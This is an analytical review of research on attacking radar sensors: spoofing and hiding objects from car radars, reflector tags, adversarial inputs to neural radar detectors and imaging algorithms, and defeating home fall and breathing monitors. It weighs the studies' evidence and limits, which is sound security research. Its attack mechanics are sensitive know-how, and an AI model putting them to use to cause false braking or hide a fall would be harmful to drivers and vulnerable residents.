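The team's spoofing equipment needed one to three microseconds to recognise the victim's chirp. If an attacker answers that same chirp, each microsecond of delay makes the ghost target appear 150 metres farther away. The team therefore answered a later frame, which works only if the radar repeats its schedule. They could reliably spoof the radar this way from up to 26 metres, provided the transmitter was within about 10 degrees of the radar's axis.

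In one scenario, the team placed a ghost 13 metres in front of the car as it waited at a red light, and Apollo kept the car stopped after the light turned green. Apollo would have driven around the ghost if it had been more than 15 metres away and a second lane had been free. In another scenario, the car was travelling at a simulated 50 km/h when a ghost appeared 27 metres ahead, and Apollo braked hard. The braking was also simulated, because the team kept the real car slow for safety.

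The most ambitious scenarios made a real obstacle seem to be in another lane. One transmitter drowned out the obstacle's echo and, together with a second transmitter, produced a ghost in a false direction. The researchers could move this ghost from 3 to 7 degrees off the axis by changing the power of one transmitter. At 40 metres, a shift of 6 degrees is about 4 metres sideways, enough to leave the lane.

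Their account of how the directions combine is less convincing. It predicts that a radar will measure the average of two synchronised transmitters' directions. For transmitters at −10 and +7 degrees, that would be −1.5 degrees, but the radar measured 4. Unequal signal strength might explain the gap. Komissarov and Wool also object that the attackers in this study made the ghosts move only by changing the ghosts' distance from one measurement to the next, so a radar that also measured speed from the phase could have detected the inconsistency.

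Ordean and Garcia describe their attack as the first wireless attack on a car-grade radar in the 77 GHz band. They placed two identical reference radars, of a type manufacturers use to calibrate driver-assistance systems, facing each other 4 metres apart. The attacker knew the victim's chirp settings but did not try to synchronise with it. Instead, the attacking radar sent chirps more often than the victim did, so that enough of them fell into the victim's listening window.

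This produced ghosts both in front of the attacking radar and behind it. Some of them moved towards the victim at well below walking pace. The paper gives two inconsistent speeds for these, 0.016 metres per second and about 0.5 km/h, and the second is nearly nine times the first. With two transmitting antennas, the attacker could produce two ghosts side by side.

The same signals also hid real objects by raising the CFAR threshold above the objects' echoes but not above the stronger ghosts. When the detector averaged the surrounding cells, it missed every real object. A variant that ranks those cells by strength instead still detected one strong metal reflector.

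Ordean and Garcia say that the attack worked consistently on their devices, but give no success rate. They also wrote the victim's detection software themselves, and report a false-alarm probability of 0.39 for one of its detectors. Taken at face value, this means that more than a third of the cells that contain only noise count as detections. A radar set to allow one false alarm in a million needs a much stronger signal to register a detection, so it would have been less likely to detect the ghosts.

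### Returning the radar's own chirp

An attacker who generates their own chirps has to copy the victim's settings and timing. *mmSpoof* (Vennam, Jain and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of that work by receiving the victim's chirp, shifting its frequency slightly and sending it back immediately. The copy therefore follows the original's starts and pauses, as well as any random jumps in frequency.

Shifting the frequency can also make the ghost appear between the attacker and the victim, where it is most likely to cause braking. Delay alone can't do this, because electronics can add a delay to a signal but can't remove its travel time, so a delayed copy always seems farther away than the attacker. A chirp's frequency rises steadily, so raising the frequency of the returned copy has the same effect on the beat frequency as shortening its travel time.

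A single shift changes both distance and speed, though. For a shift of size F, the two changes are

Δd = cF/2S and Δv = cF/2f₀

where S is the slope of the chirp and f₀ its starting frequency. An attacker who chooses F for the distance alone gets an arbitrary speed with it.

Vennam and colleagues controlled the ghost's distance and speed separately by using the fact that phase repeats after a full turn. As F grows, the measured speed runs through its whole range and starts again from the bottom, while the distance changes very little. On their radar, one full cycle of speeds moved the ghost by only about 30 centimetres, so the attacker can choose a distance to the nearest 30 centimetres and still pick any speed the radar can measure.

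The calculation requires some of the radar's settings, which the device measures from the signals it receives. In 100 trials at distances between 5 and 100 metres, its median errors in chirp duration and slope were below 0.05%. Ordean and Garcia gave their attacker these settings beforehand.

The researchers tested the attack outdoors on a 24 GHz reference radar. In the static tests, the radar and the device were between 30 and 100 metres apart. With the device on a car 35 metres away, they made the radar measure 25, 15 or 5 metres and raised the signal strength to suit the shorter distances. In a further test, with the radar on a moving car and the device standing still, they added 30 metres to the measured distance and 2 metres per second to the speed. This offset lasted about 20 seconds in the recordings.

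For the moving car, the paper reports median "success rates" of 98.23% for distance and 97.34% for speed. These figures are 100% minus the error, not the share of attempts that worked, so the radar's reading typically differed from the intended one by 1.8% in distance and 2.7% in speed. For a ghost at 30 metres, the typical distance error would be about half a metre, and the worst, about 7%, would be roughly 2 metres. These errors are small for an attacker who wants a car to brake. The researchers removed outliers from the recorded distances before plotting the result.

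Vennam and colleagues name several limits of their device. It cannot change the direction of a ghost. A second radar in another frequency band would not detect the ghost, and a high-resolution radar might reveal that it lacks the shape of a car. A radar that changed the slope of its chirps faster than the device could measure it would also disrupt the device's calculation, but would need more complicated processing.

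This device and the Duke group's MadRadar (2024) can both measure a radar's settings, so keeping those settings secret now protects a radar less than it seemed to in 2021.

### Tags without electronics

An attacker can also change the scene without transmitting anything. In *MetaWave* (2023), Chen, Li and colleagues attached tags to objects or placed them nearby. Some tags absorb the radar's signal and weaken the echo. Others reflect it strongly and produce a false echo. A third kind changes its polarisation, the direction in which the wave oscillates. The researchers estimated that each tag costs about ten dollars. A check for the electronic traits of a foreign transmitter did little better than guessing, because the echo still begins as the radar's own signal.

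The victim radar was a 24 GHz sensor that cost less than $300 and was usually 4 metres from the object. Across 20 indoor and outdoor locations, the attacks succeeded on the first attempt in 97% of trials targeting distance, 96% targeting direction and 91% targeting speed.

An attack counted as successful if the radar missed a real object, detected a false one, or made an error of more than 0.9 metres in distance, 10 degrees in angle or 0.19 metres per second in speed. The speed threshold is less than 1 km/h, an error that would rarely matter to a car, but the typical speed error was much larger, at 2.5 metres per second. The average distance error was 1.3 metres, which could matter to a robot at close range but hardly to a car 50 metres from an obstacle. Missed objects are more serious, but the overall percentages do not separate them from inaccurate measurements.

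The researchers also tested more specific scenes. A tag over a rock 3 metres away hid the rock in 88% of trials. A tag beside the road made the sensor report the tag and miss a pedestrian in front of the vehicle in 89%. A tag under a drone produced a false obstacle in 95%. When the sensor moved towards the target at 1 metre per second, attacks on distance still worked in 92% of trials and attacks on direction in 93%. That speed is a slow walk, so these results are weak evidence about a car at 50 km/h, which passes through the useful angles in a fraction of the time.

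An absorbing tag would probably do less against a car radar than these percentages suggest, but it would not be harmless. The material's rating implies that it cuts the power of an echo to about a hundredth. Because an echo's power falls with the fourth power of distance, a radar could detect a fully covered object at only about a third of the usual range, or about 50 metres instead of 160. Chen and colleagues give a stopping distance of 73 metres for a car at 96 km/h, so the radar would detect the object too late on a fast road, though in time at town speeds. If part of the object were uncovered, the radar would detect it from farther away.

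When Chen and colleagues placed the tags by judgement, fewer than 5% of the attacks on distance and direction worked. When they used a simulation of the scene to choose the tags' design and position, more than 99% worked. They tried manual placement only twice for each setting, so the exact gap is uncertain. The tags are low-cost, but an attacker would need to model the scene first to get the higher success rate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test professional products.

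### How close the experiments come to a road

The table compares the five experiments by the radar attacked and the conditions of the test.

| Experiment | Radar attacked | Setting | What the attacker had to know | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun and colleagues, 2020 | 60 GHz sensor on a test car | Parking lot, about 16 km/h | Waveform, from the data sheet | Reliable up to 26 m; no success rate |
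| Komissarov and Wool, 2021 | Programmable radio at 1 GHz | Bench test over cables | Radar settings, true distance and speed | Consistent false distance and speed in 15 runs per scenario |
| Ordean and Garcia, 2022 | 77 GHz reference radar | Wireless, 4 m apart, both still | Chirp settings | Ghosts, and real objects hidden; no success rate |
| Vennam and colleagues, 2023 | 24 GHz reference radar | Outdoors, 30–100 m; also a moving car | Nothing in advance | Median error of 1.8% in distance, 2.7% in speed |
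| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | 24 GHz sensor under $300 | Mostly 4 m, standing still | Signal type and layout of the scene | 91–97% success, by their own limits |

None of the five studies attacked the built-in radar of a production car. The most realistic distances and movements were tested with a 24 GHz radar, outside the band that most current car radars use. The only wireless test within the car radar band covered 4 metres, with both radars stationary. Vennam's method should in theory also work at 77 GHz, because the principle of the frequency shift does not depend on the band, but experiments would need to show whether the equipment would be as accurate there.

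Most of the radars attacked in these studies used conventional signal processing, and a neural network might reject a ghost target that passes a detection threshold. Komissarov and Wool note that researchers who attacked lidar found that simple spoofing was not enough against learned detectors.

An attack can depend on conditions that its paper never reports, as Kim and colleagues found for other sensors. Some of the conditions are easy to find in the radar studies. The attacker in Komissarov and Wool's scenario has to drive in front of the victim, know the radar's settings, track the real distance and speed, and send a signal strong enough to mask the echo from their own car. Sun's attackers need a radar that repeats its schedule, and they need several transmitters to fake a direction. Chen's attackers need the scene to stay roughly as they modelled it.

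Some of these conditions are harder for an attacker to meet than others. A driver can easily get in front of another car, and since 2023 a device has been able to measure the radar's settings. Aiming at a moving radar for several seconds is harder, but Vennam's recordings with a moving car suggest that it is feasible, at least when the attacker stands still. The recordings also partly meet the continuity condition in the survey by Zhang's group, since 20 seconds is far longer than a car needs to begin braking.

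The best-supported attack therefore creates a ghost object that seems closer than the vehicle carrying the attacker's equipment and lies in the same direction. This attack doesn't require a false angle, and it uses the attacker's advantage in signal strength. There is weaker evidence that an attacker can hide a real obstacle from a moving car. Ordean and Garcia hid an obstacle between stationary radars, and Chen's team hid one at a few metres. Sun's team made an obstacle appear outside the lane, using several transmitters and a car moving at parking speed.

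## Does the neural network add a weakness of its own?

A neural network can add a weakness, because an attacker can target whatever the network has learned to rely on. In the clearest evidence, from 2023, two small reflecting objects on a parked car hid it from a learned detector in 93% of radar frames. But the same detector largely withstood a spoofing method designed for conventional processing, and in a 2026 comparison of imaging algorithms, the learned ones were harder to deceive than the classical ones. Whether a network makes a radar more vulnerable seems to depend on the attack and on the network's task.

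### The attacker's calculation

An attacker looks for the small change to the input that increases the network's error the most:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

As before, f is the network, x the genuine input and δ a disturbance of size at most ε. The correct answer is y, and L measures how wrong the output is. In *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems*, Guesmi and Alouani (2022) instead look for the smallest disturbance that changes the network's answer.

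If the attacker can edit the data file, δ can be any set of numbers within the limit. A range-Doppler map with 256 distances and 128 speeds gives the attacker 32,768 values to choose independently. An attacker outside the radar can't choose these values. They choose a signal to send or an object to build, and physics determines what happens to the map. If p is the attacker's choice, e is the set of conditions (distance, angle, timing, background) and T(p, e) is the input that results, the problem becomes

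maximise the average of L(f(T(p, e)), y) over the conditions e

with p limited to what the attacker can send or build. Most of the disturbances available in a file correspond to no possible p. The attacker also has to fix p before knowing e, so a single signal or object has to work under many conditions.

*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) formulates this physical version of the problem for cognitive radars, which adapt to the signals they receive. It accounts for the distortion between transmitter and receiver, and keeps the disturbance small enough to pass for receiver noise and natural clutter. The attacker knows the format of the radar's input but not the network's parameters.

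### What radio waves cannot do

If a radar has four receiving antennas, someone editing its data can set four independent values for each distance and speed, one per antenna. A single distant transmitter can't set these values independently, because its direction fixes how they differ between antennas.

The Fourier transforms also restrict the attacker. One cell in a range-Doppler map corresponds to a steady oscillation that lasts through a run of chirps. To change only that cell, the attacker has to keep the right frequency and phase for the entire run, because any slip spreads energy into other cells.

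Removing energy is harder than adding it. An attacker editing a file can enter a smaller number, but over the air they have to send a wave that arrives in the opposite phase to the echo and cancels it. If the two waves are equally strong but the phase is off by φ, the share of the echo's power that remains is 4 sin²(φ/2). An error of 30 degrees leaves 27% of the power, 60 degrees leaves all of it, and anything larger makes the echo stronger. At 77 GHz, 60 degrees corresponds to about 0.65 millimetres of path, so the attacker would have to know the distances to a moving car to within a fraction of a millimetre.

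Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* that it was unclear whether adversarial radio signals would work over the air at all. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (2024) showed that sound disturbances obeying the wave equation could still fool neural classifiers, but it left radio waves for later study. Experiments on vehicles have not settled the question for radio. A 2026 survey by Khan and colleagues of attacks on cameras, lidar and radar still lists limited real-world testing among the main gaps in the research.

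### Noise that has to arrive on time

Guesmi and Alouani measured the effect of one physical condition, timing. They used an ultra-wideband radar, which sends very short pulses instead of chirps. An object's material, shape and size distort the returning pulse, and a small network learned to use these distortions to tell cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams apart. The researchers recorded the echoes outdoors on a university campus over three months. The network classified 99.31% of 294 test recordings correctly.

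The researchers then computed noise using full knowledge of the network and added it to the recordings in software. At a very low noise limit and with perfect timing, the network misclassified 87% of the recordings. When the same noise started at a random moment, the network misclassified 1%. The noise was just as strong, but it no longer lined up with the parts of the echo it was computed for. Each recording covers less than a tenth of a microsecond, so an attacker on a street would struggle to time the noise correctly.

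Guesmi and Alouani recovered much of the effect by computing a single noise pattern that works for many echoes and delays. They kept it within the frequencies of genuine echoes, so that a filter could not remove it without damaging the echoes too. This pattern caused errors in 84% of recordings, but at a noise limit 25 times as high as in the test with perfect timing. In this experiment, making the attack work without precise timing therefore required a much stronger signal, which makes the attack easier to notice.

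Comparing the computed noise with random noise helps to separate the network's own weakness from plain jamming. At a limit of 0.02 on the study's scale, the computed noise caused errors in more than 54% of recordings, and random noise of the same size caused errors in 17%. About a third of the effect therefore required no knowledge of the network. The rest did, and it is the study's best evidence that using a network helps an attacker. The study did not include a conventional classifier, so its results do not show whether one would have made fewer errors with the same noise.

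The experiments used real radar echoes, but the reported figures come from attacks that were not carried out physically. Guesmi and Alouani report that the attack also worked at different distances if they raised the noise to compensate, but they give no success rates for those tests. The attack failed when the attacker had no clear line of sight to the radar.

### Moving points in a recording

Many car radars pass only a point cloud to later software. The first attacks on networks that classify such clouds used three-dimensional models of everyday objects. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018) reported success rates above 99% against PointNet, a widely used network that takes a set of points as input. The attacks shifted existing points slightly or added new ones. *Nudge Attacks on Point-Cloud DNNs* (2020) argued that most such attacks change many points and were designed without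 regard to how hard that would be in real life.

Hadad, Stainvas and Bilik (2025) applied this type of attack to car radar in *Adversarial Attack on Automotive Radar Point Cloud Classifiers*. They built R-PointNet, a version of PointNet that uses radar-specific features and classifies objects from points collected over a few frames. They then adapted a standard attack to radar data and tested it on recorded measurements. They found that a disturbance too small to distinguish could "dramatically degrade radar classification performance".

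This attack was carried out on recordings. Over the air, an attacker can't move a point in the cloud directly and has to change the radio energy before the radar applies the CFAR threshold. A signal too weak to pass the threshold may have no effect on the cloud, while a stronger one creates a new point with its own position, speed and strength.

*Hide in Thicket* (2024) examines why attacks on general 3D point clouds lose their effect when they are turned into physical objects. Much of the digital effect comes from isolated points, from points that move without changing the object's shape, and from rotating or shifting the whole object. None of these survives well in a manufactured object. The paper does not study radar, but the problem is probably worse there. Clustering may discard isolated points, and at longer distances the radar's angle error would be much larger than a shift of a few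 centimetres.

Hadad and colleagues provide evidence that a radar classifier can be oversensitive to its input, but we can infer little from their result about how often someone beside a road could exploit this.

### Reflectors on a parked car

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *TileMask*, transmitted nothing and so avoided the problem of timing. A car's echo is the sum of reflections from many patches of its surface. A flat metal patch reflects most of the energy in one direction, roughly like a mirror, so its tilt determines how much returns to the radar. The researchers covered a few areas of the car with metal surfaces at different tilts, which changed the pattern of echo strengths that the detector relied on. Han and colleagues class such attacks as object-level spoofing because a physical object, rather than a transmitter, alters the signal.

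Their main target was RODNet, a network that takes a sequence of range-angle maps and reports the position and class of each vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. The researchers had full knowledge of the network, which makes this a white-box attack. They calculated how much the network's confidence depended on the echo from each part of the car's rear. The parts that mattered were concentrated in a few areas, mostly near where the echoes were strongest, so a few small objects could cover them.

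In the physical test, a car with a radar on its front drove towards a parked saloon, from 20 metres away to 2 metres away. The researchers made 40 approaches with the objects attached and 40 without, divided among four places with different surroundings, none of which they had used when designing the objects. RODNet detected the parked car in 95% of 2,243 frames without the objects, and in 7% of 2,316 frames with two objects attached.

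Zhu and colleagues report a success rate of 93%, meaning that the network did not detect the target in 93% of frames. The network also misses an untouched car in about 5% of frames. The success rate does not measure how often the car stayed hidden for a whole approach. In an average approach of 58 frames, the network detected the car in four.

The detection distance matters more than the average detection rate. RODNet did not detect the car in any frame beyond 8 metres, and detected it in 20% of frames within 8 metres. A vehicle braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs 8 metres to stop from about 40 km/h, even if it reacts instantly. At higher speeds, RODNet would detect the car too late to prevent a collision, unless another sensor had already detected it. But the test began at 20 metres, which is the braking distance from about 64 km/h. Above that speed, the outcome would depend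 on whether RODNet detects the car from farther away, which the experiment did not test.

In some ways, this test was closer to real driving than most of the spoofing experiments. The radar was moving and of a type common in driving research, and the attack needed no equipment to follow the radar. Metal reflects both at 18 to 40 GHz and near 77 GHz, where car radars usually operate. According to Zhu and colleagues, the absorbing tags that Chen's team tested in the same year would not have worked here because their material is made for the lower range.

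#### Is the network really the cause?

Several comparisons suggest that the attack's success depends mainly on the finer pattern of reflections. Covering part of a car with metal could make it harder to detect for any kind of processing, but two flat metal boards with twice the total area, placed at random, had a success rate of only 7%, barely more than an untouched car. Optimising the boards' size, position and tilt raised the rate to 30%, still far below the attack's 93%.

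Retraining results also suggest that the network adds a weakness of its own. Zhu and colleagues trained a new version of RODNet to spread its attention over more of the car, then simulated the same type of attack on it. The attack's success rate fell from 92% to 34%. Since the radar had not changed either, at least some of the weakness must have come from what the original network had learned.

The objects also worked against other networks, though less well. Those designed for RODNet hid the car from three other detectors in 50% to 72% of simulated frames, compared with 85% to 95% for objects designed for each of those detectors. Keeping the network secret would therefore reduce the danger but not remove it. The effect also depended on the target's shape. The objects hid a second real saloon in 88% of 1,186 frames but a simulated SUV in 38%. In a physical test, another pair of objects, designed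 for a pedestrian, reduced RODNet's detection rate from 89% to 5% of frames.

The study does not show how conventional processing would have handled the same objects. A CFAR detector would probably have kept some points from the parked car, because most of the car's metal remained uncovered and the detector does not require a return to look like a car. It might also have lost the strongest points, since the objects covered areas close to those with the strongest echoes.

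#### Why spoofing did worse

Zhu and colleagues also claim that earlier spoofing methods "can not effectively fool" learned detectors. They tested a 2021 method that hides a car by adding a stronger false object. Conventional processing that reports only the strongest reflection in an area then reports the false object and misses the car. RODNet still detected the real car in 85% of frames. The researchers attribute this to the network's use of the car's pattern of echo strengths, which the false signal leaves intact.

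If this is right, the network made the radar stronger against one attack and weaker against another, but the evidence is more limited than the wording suggests. The researchers added the false signal to received data in software rather than transmitting it. They tried only one method and measured only whether the network still detected the real car. They did not report whether it also accepted the false object as a vehicle, an error that could be enough to make a car brake. The best-supported spoofing attacks create a ghost target, so the 15% figure gives little reassurance about them.

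### Imaging algorithms and injected signals

The strongest evidence that neural networks are not generally weaker than classical algorithms comes from millimetre-wave imaging, which many passenger scanners use. Dorje, Madden and colleagues attacked five classical and five learning-based algorithms that turn radar measurements into a picture (*Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, 2026).

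An imaging radar records echoes from many antenna positions. If the scene is divided into small cells, the measurement follows

y = Hα + y_attack + v

The list y contains one measurement for each antenna position, and α contains the reflectivity of each cell. The matrix H describes how the wave weakens and changes phase between each antenna position and each cell. The attacker's contribution is y_attack, and v is noise.

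The simplest classical method, back-projection, reverses the phase changes by multiplying the measurements by H*, the conjugate transpose of H:

image = H*y = H*Hα + H*y_attack + H*v

This calculation is linear, so the image is a sum of separate parts. The term H*y_attack is the image that the algorithm would produce from the attacker's signal alone. The algorithm adds this to the genuine image without checking whether the two are consistent. If a cell would have had a value of 5 and the injected signal contributes −5, the cell appears dark. Doubling the injected signal doubles its contribution, whatever object is in front of the scanner. An attacker who knows the system can therefore predict the result exactly.

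A learned algorithm can process an injected signal differently depending on the echo already present. Training may also have made it more likely to produce images that resemble its examples, which could weaken an injected signal that does not fit. But the network could also strengthen the signal, since a small change to its input can have a large effect on its output. Only an experiment can show which tendency is stronger.

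#### What the comparison found

Dorje and colleagues tried to make the object disappear, replace it with a different object, and spoil the image with random signals. They compared each attacked image with the image the same algorithm produced without an attack, and with the image the attacker wanted. The table gives the structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. Attack power is relative to the scanner's own signal, and every figure is an average over five algorithms.

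| Attack | Algorithms | Similarity to the normal image | Similarity to the attacker's image | Attack power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hide the object | Classical | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| | Learned | 0.18 | 0.57 | 4.6 |
| Hide it with limited power | Classical | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.1 |
| | Learned | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| Swap the object | Classical | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| | Learned | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
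| Swap it with limited power | Classical | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.1 |
| | Learned | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.1 |
| Random signal | Classical | 0.01 | – | 10 |
| | Learned | 0.21 | – | 10 |

With no limit on power, hiding an object from the learned algorithms took about 20 times as much power as hiding it from the classical ones, and the result was still less convincing. Much of that ratio comes from one learned algorithm, which needed a power of 12.5. Without it, the average for the learned algorithms is about 2.6, still more than ten times the classical figure.

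The tests with limited power are easier to interpret because every algorithm faced an equally strong signal. When the attacker's signal had a tenth of the scanner's power, images from the classical algorithms mostly resembled the blank image the attacker wanted, while those from the learned algorithms stayed closer to the normal image. The results were less consistent when the attacker tried to swap one object for another. In that test, one learned algorithm, based on a vision transformer (a type of network common in image recognition), produced an image closer to the attacker's target than to the normal image.

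The study also measured peak signal-to-noise ratio, a score in decibels that rises as two images become more alike. For hidden objects, similarity to the attacker's image averaged 40 decibels for the classical algorithms and 24 decibels for the learned ones. Back-projection scored 84 decibels, which raises the classical average a good deal. The other four classical algorithms ranged from about 23 to 43 decibels, so their scores overlap with those of the learned ones.

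Linearity explains why back-projection is so easy to control, but it doesn't explain all the differences. One classical algorithm, based on compressive sensing, uses a nonlinear search for a simple scene that fits the measurements, yet hiding an object from it required only 0.08 of the scanner's power. Two other classical algorithms required nearly 0.5, about eight times as much as back-projection. With limited power, their attacked images were about as close to the normal image as to the blank one by the decibel score. Classical and learned algorithms are therefore less clearly separated than the averages suggest.

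#### How far the result reaches

Dorje and colleagues simulated the attacks by combining real measurements in software. They recorded echoes from more than ten objects and about 40,000 attack waveforms sent by a second radar. They obtained each attack waveform by measuring with and without the second radar and subtracting one recording from the other. Many attempts failed because the two radars were not synchronised well enough. A complete attack on a working scanner would require synchronising them at every antenna position, which the researchers say low-cost hardware cannot currently do.

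The simulated attacker knew the antenna positions, the timing and the transmitted signals, and could observe or reconstruct the echo the scanner received. The researchers argue that someone could buy an identical scanner and practise on it. This would reveal how the scanner works, but the echo also depends on how a particular person stands in it. The random attack doesn't need most of this knowledge, but it needs ten times the scanner's power and leaves a blank image. In a passenger scanner, a blank image would alert the staff, because every scan should show a person.

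The power figures are better for comparing algorithms than for predicting what equipment an attacker would need, because the model weakens the genuine echo with distance but not the injected signal.

Some features of the comparison may favour the learned algorithms. Three of them worked only on simulated measurements, because their developers had trained them on such data. The general finding does not depend on those three, since the other two also took more power to attack than any classical algorithm in the unlimited tests. The scores also compare each attacked image with the same algorithm's normal image, not with the real object, so a network that produced much the same image from any input would appear robust.

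The search for an attack was probably also less thorough for the learned algorithms. A standard search will find the single best attack on a linear algorithm, but on a network it can stop at an attack that is only better than similar ones. A better search might therefore find an attack on the network that needs less power than was measured. Researchers elsewhere have wrongly judged a defence to be strong because the attack they tested it with was weak.

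Even with these reservations, the study casts doubt on a suggestion by Vennam's team that high-resolution radar imaging might expose a false object because it would lack a realistic shape. In Dorje's simulations, an attacker with enough information could make the shape realistic.

### What "weaker" can mean

The imaging result does not transfer directly to cars. TileMask made a detector miss a vehicle, and the attacks on ultra-wideband echoes and point clouds made a classifier choose the wrong label. Dorje's algorithms don't detect or classify objects but produce a picture, which a guard or another network then has to interpret. Even if a learned reconstruction resists injected signals, adversarial input could still easily deceive a classifier that uses its pictures.

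*A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing* (2025) reported the opposite result for a different task, finding the direction of a signal. It compared neural networks with a classical statistical method, the generalised likelihood ratio test, which calculates how well the measurements fit each possible explanation and chooses the best. In simulations, the test remained accurate under adversarial interference, while networks with three different defences became less accurate as the interference grew stronger. Without interference, the network did as well as the test.

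One explanation fits both results. A method resists an attack when the attack conflicts with a strong assumption built into the method. The direction-finding test contains an exact model of how a signal from each direction should look at the antennas, so a disturbance designed to confuse a network does not match any false direction well. Back-projection assumes nothing about the scene and produces whatever image the signals add up to, while a trained network has learned something about what objects look like. RODNet had learned to associate cars with a certain pattern of echo strengths. This helped it when a spoofer added a false object and left the pattern intact, but hurt it when someone changed the pattern. No study has tested this explanation, but it suggests that engineers should ask what an algorithm assumes before they ask whether it is learned.

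Learned detectors can also offer weaker guarantees. A conventional CFAR detector has a known false-alarm rate as long as the background noise follows its assumptions. *CFARnet* (2022) pointed out that learned detectors of the time lacked this property, so their false-alarm rate could change with the conditions, and proposed a way to train networks that keep the rate constant. A missing guarantee is a problem even without an attack, because an engineer who has to limit false braking to a fixed number per hour needs to know how the false-alarm rate changes in unfamiliar noise.

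Roldan, Palffy and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft Dataset*, trained a network to produce point clouds from radar data, with lidar as the reference. The distance between nearest neighbours in the radar and lidar clouds was 77% smaller than with conventional CFAR detectors. A carmaker that removed such a network to avoid adversarial input would lose much of this accuracy and could miss more real objects in ordinary driving.

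Some weaknesses in radar sensing do not come from the neural network. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) traces passive attacks on millimetre-wave sensing to the assumption that reflections are natural, when someone may have engineered them. Conventional detectors make the same assumption, so replacing the network with one would not remove this weakness.

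The evidence supports only the claim that some learned detectors have a weakness that an attacker can exploit physically, at distances that matter for braking, without transmitting anything. It does not show that conventional processing would be safer against the same attack. Researchers could test this without devising a new attack by running a CFAR detector and a tracker on recordings like those of the parked car, with and without the reflectors, and counting how often each system loses the car.

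## How exposed are small radars that monitor people?

Small radars that monitor people are in some respects easier to attack than car radars. An attacker can buy the same product and study it before attacking the installed device, which never moves and often has no second sensor to check its readings against. In experiments, researchers have deceived systems that recognize gestures, measure breathing and detect intruders. But many of the highest success rates come from attacks that altered data inside the system or targeted Wi-Fi sensing, so they are limited evidence of how well an attack would work on a radar on a bedroom wall.

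### What differs from a car

A radar fall monitor stays in place for months or years, so an attacker who fails one day can try again the next on the same device, whereas a car passes an attacker in seconds. The monitor may also be the only sensor in the room, while a car usually carries several kinds. People rarely look at the monitor's output unless it raises an alarm.

Price limits the size of the models that small radars use. Ozbulak and colleagues compared two gesture-recognition networks, one with about 647,000 parameters (2.9 megabytes) and one with 8.1 million (32.9 megabytes). The smaller network was about as accurate and roughly seven to nine times faster on the same hardware, so a manufacturer has little reason to pay for the larger one.

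In the Ghent design, the radar sends its data to a small server in the home. An edge device runs the model on its own processor, so it has no link to a server that an attacker could tamper with. But the model is then in a product that anyone can buy and take apart.

An attacker's main obstacle is access. Most physical attacks require getting into the room or close to it, so the likely attackers are relatives, visitors, care staff, neighbours and burglars. Manufacturers have little guidance on what to defend against. Han and colleagues say security standards specific to radio sensing are urgently needed.

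### From a wrong output to an injury

An attack can hide a fall only if it is running when the person falls, and nobody knows when that will be. An attacker using radio would have to disturb the radar for days or weeks without making it report a fault. Tampering with the device is more practical because the attacker only has to raise its alarm threshold or replace its model once. The next fall then goes unreported, and the person may lie on the floor for hours.

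Triggering a false fall alarm is much easier than hiding a real fall, because the attacker can choose a moment when the room is empty and needs to succeed only once. A single false alarm wastes a carer's time, but after many of them the carer may respond slowly or switch the alarm off. A real fall then has the same result as one the radar missed.

A false breathing signal doesn't need precise timing either. If something near the bed repeats the pattern of normal breathing, the radar may keep reporting breathing after the patient has stopped.

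Intrusion detection is the most likely target for an outsider, because intruders have an obvious motive, choose when to enter, and need to deceive the alarm only while they cross the monitored area. Faking a vital sign or disabling a fall alarm would mostly interest someone who wants to harm a particular person.

### Altering data behind the antenna

In experiments published in 2020 and as a preprint in 2021, the Ghent group measured how much an attacker's knowledge matters. Nine people performed six gestures, such as swiping left or giving a thumbs up, in front of a low-power FMCW radar, producing 2,347 recordings averaging 2.16 seconds. The researchers trained each network design twice, once on each of two groups with nobody in common, to simulate an attacker who has similar data but not the target's own.

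Each attack was meant to make the network output a particular wrong gesture. The altered values had to stay within the range found in real recordings, and the attacker had one second to compute the changes, as if intercepting the data on its way to the network. The table gives the share of 1,000 attempts that succeeded. Its ranges cover two methods of computing the changes. The padding attack is explained below.

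| What the attacker has | Attack computed on the small network | Attack computed on the large network | Padding attack, small / large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The target network itself (white-box) | 97–100% | 99–100% | 84% / 74% |
| The same design, trained on other people | 54–79% | 31–35% | 68% / 51% |
| The same training data, but another design | 30–35% | 27–28% | 48% / 28% |
| Only similar data and another design | 21–30% | 18–19% | 41% / 25% |

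Even the lowest rate is higher than chance errors would explain. The networks misclassified about 26% to 33% of ordinary recordings of people who were not in the training data. If these errors were spread evenly across the other five gestures, only 5% to 7% of recordings would be classified as the attacker's chosen gesture by accident. A product that misclassifies a quarter of gestures without an attacker is also not ready to be used for important decisions.

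Attacks passed more easily between the two versions of the small network than between those of the large one, but this doesn't necessarily mean the small network is weaker. The researchers attribute part of the gap to the one-second time limit, because each step takes longer on the large network and the attacker therefore completes fewer of them.

#### Changing only the empty frames

The networks take 50 frames per gesture. If a gesture is shorter, the software fills the remaining places with a neutral frame, called padding. A left swipe lasts 1.6 seconds on average, which leaves about a quarter of the 50 frames as padding. Ozbulak and colleagues changed only the padding. When the attacker had full knowledge of the small network, this still produced the chosen wrong answer in 84% of attempts. The attacker can compute the altered padding once and reuse it, so the one-second limit no longer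 matters.

An attacker could not carry out this attack by radio, because the software adds the padding after the radar receives the signal. The attack also fails on gestures that fill all 50 frames. A product that analyses a continuous stream might not use padding. Its network would then receive real frames of a quiet room before and after each gesture. An attacker might be able to disturb those frames by radio, but the study did not test this.

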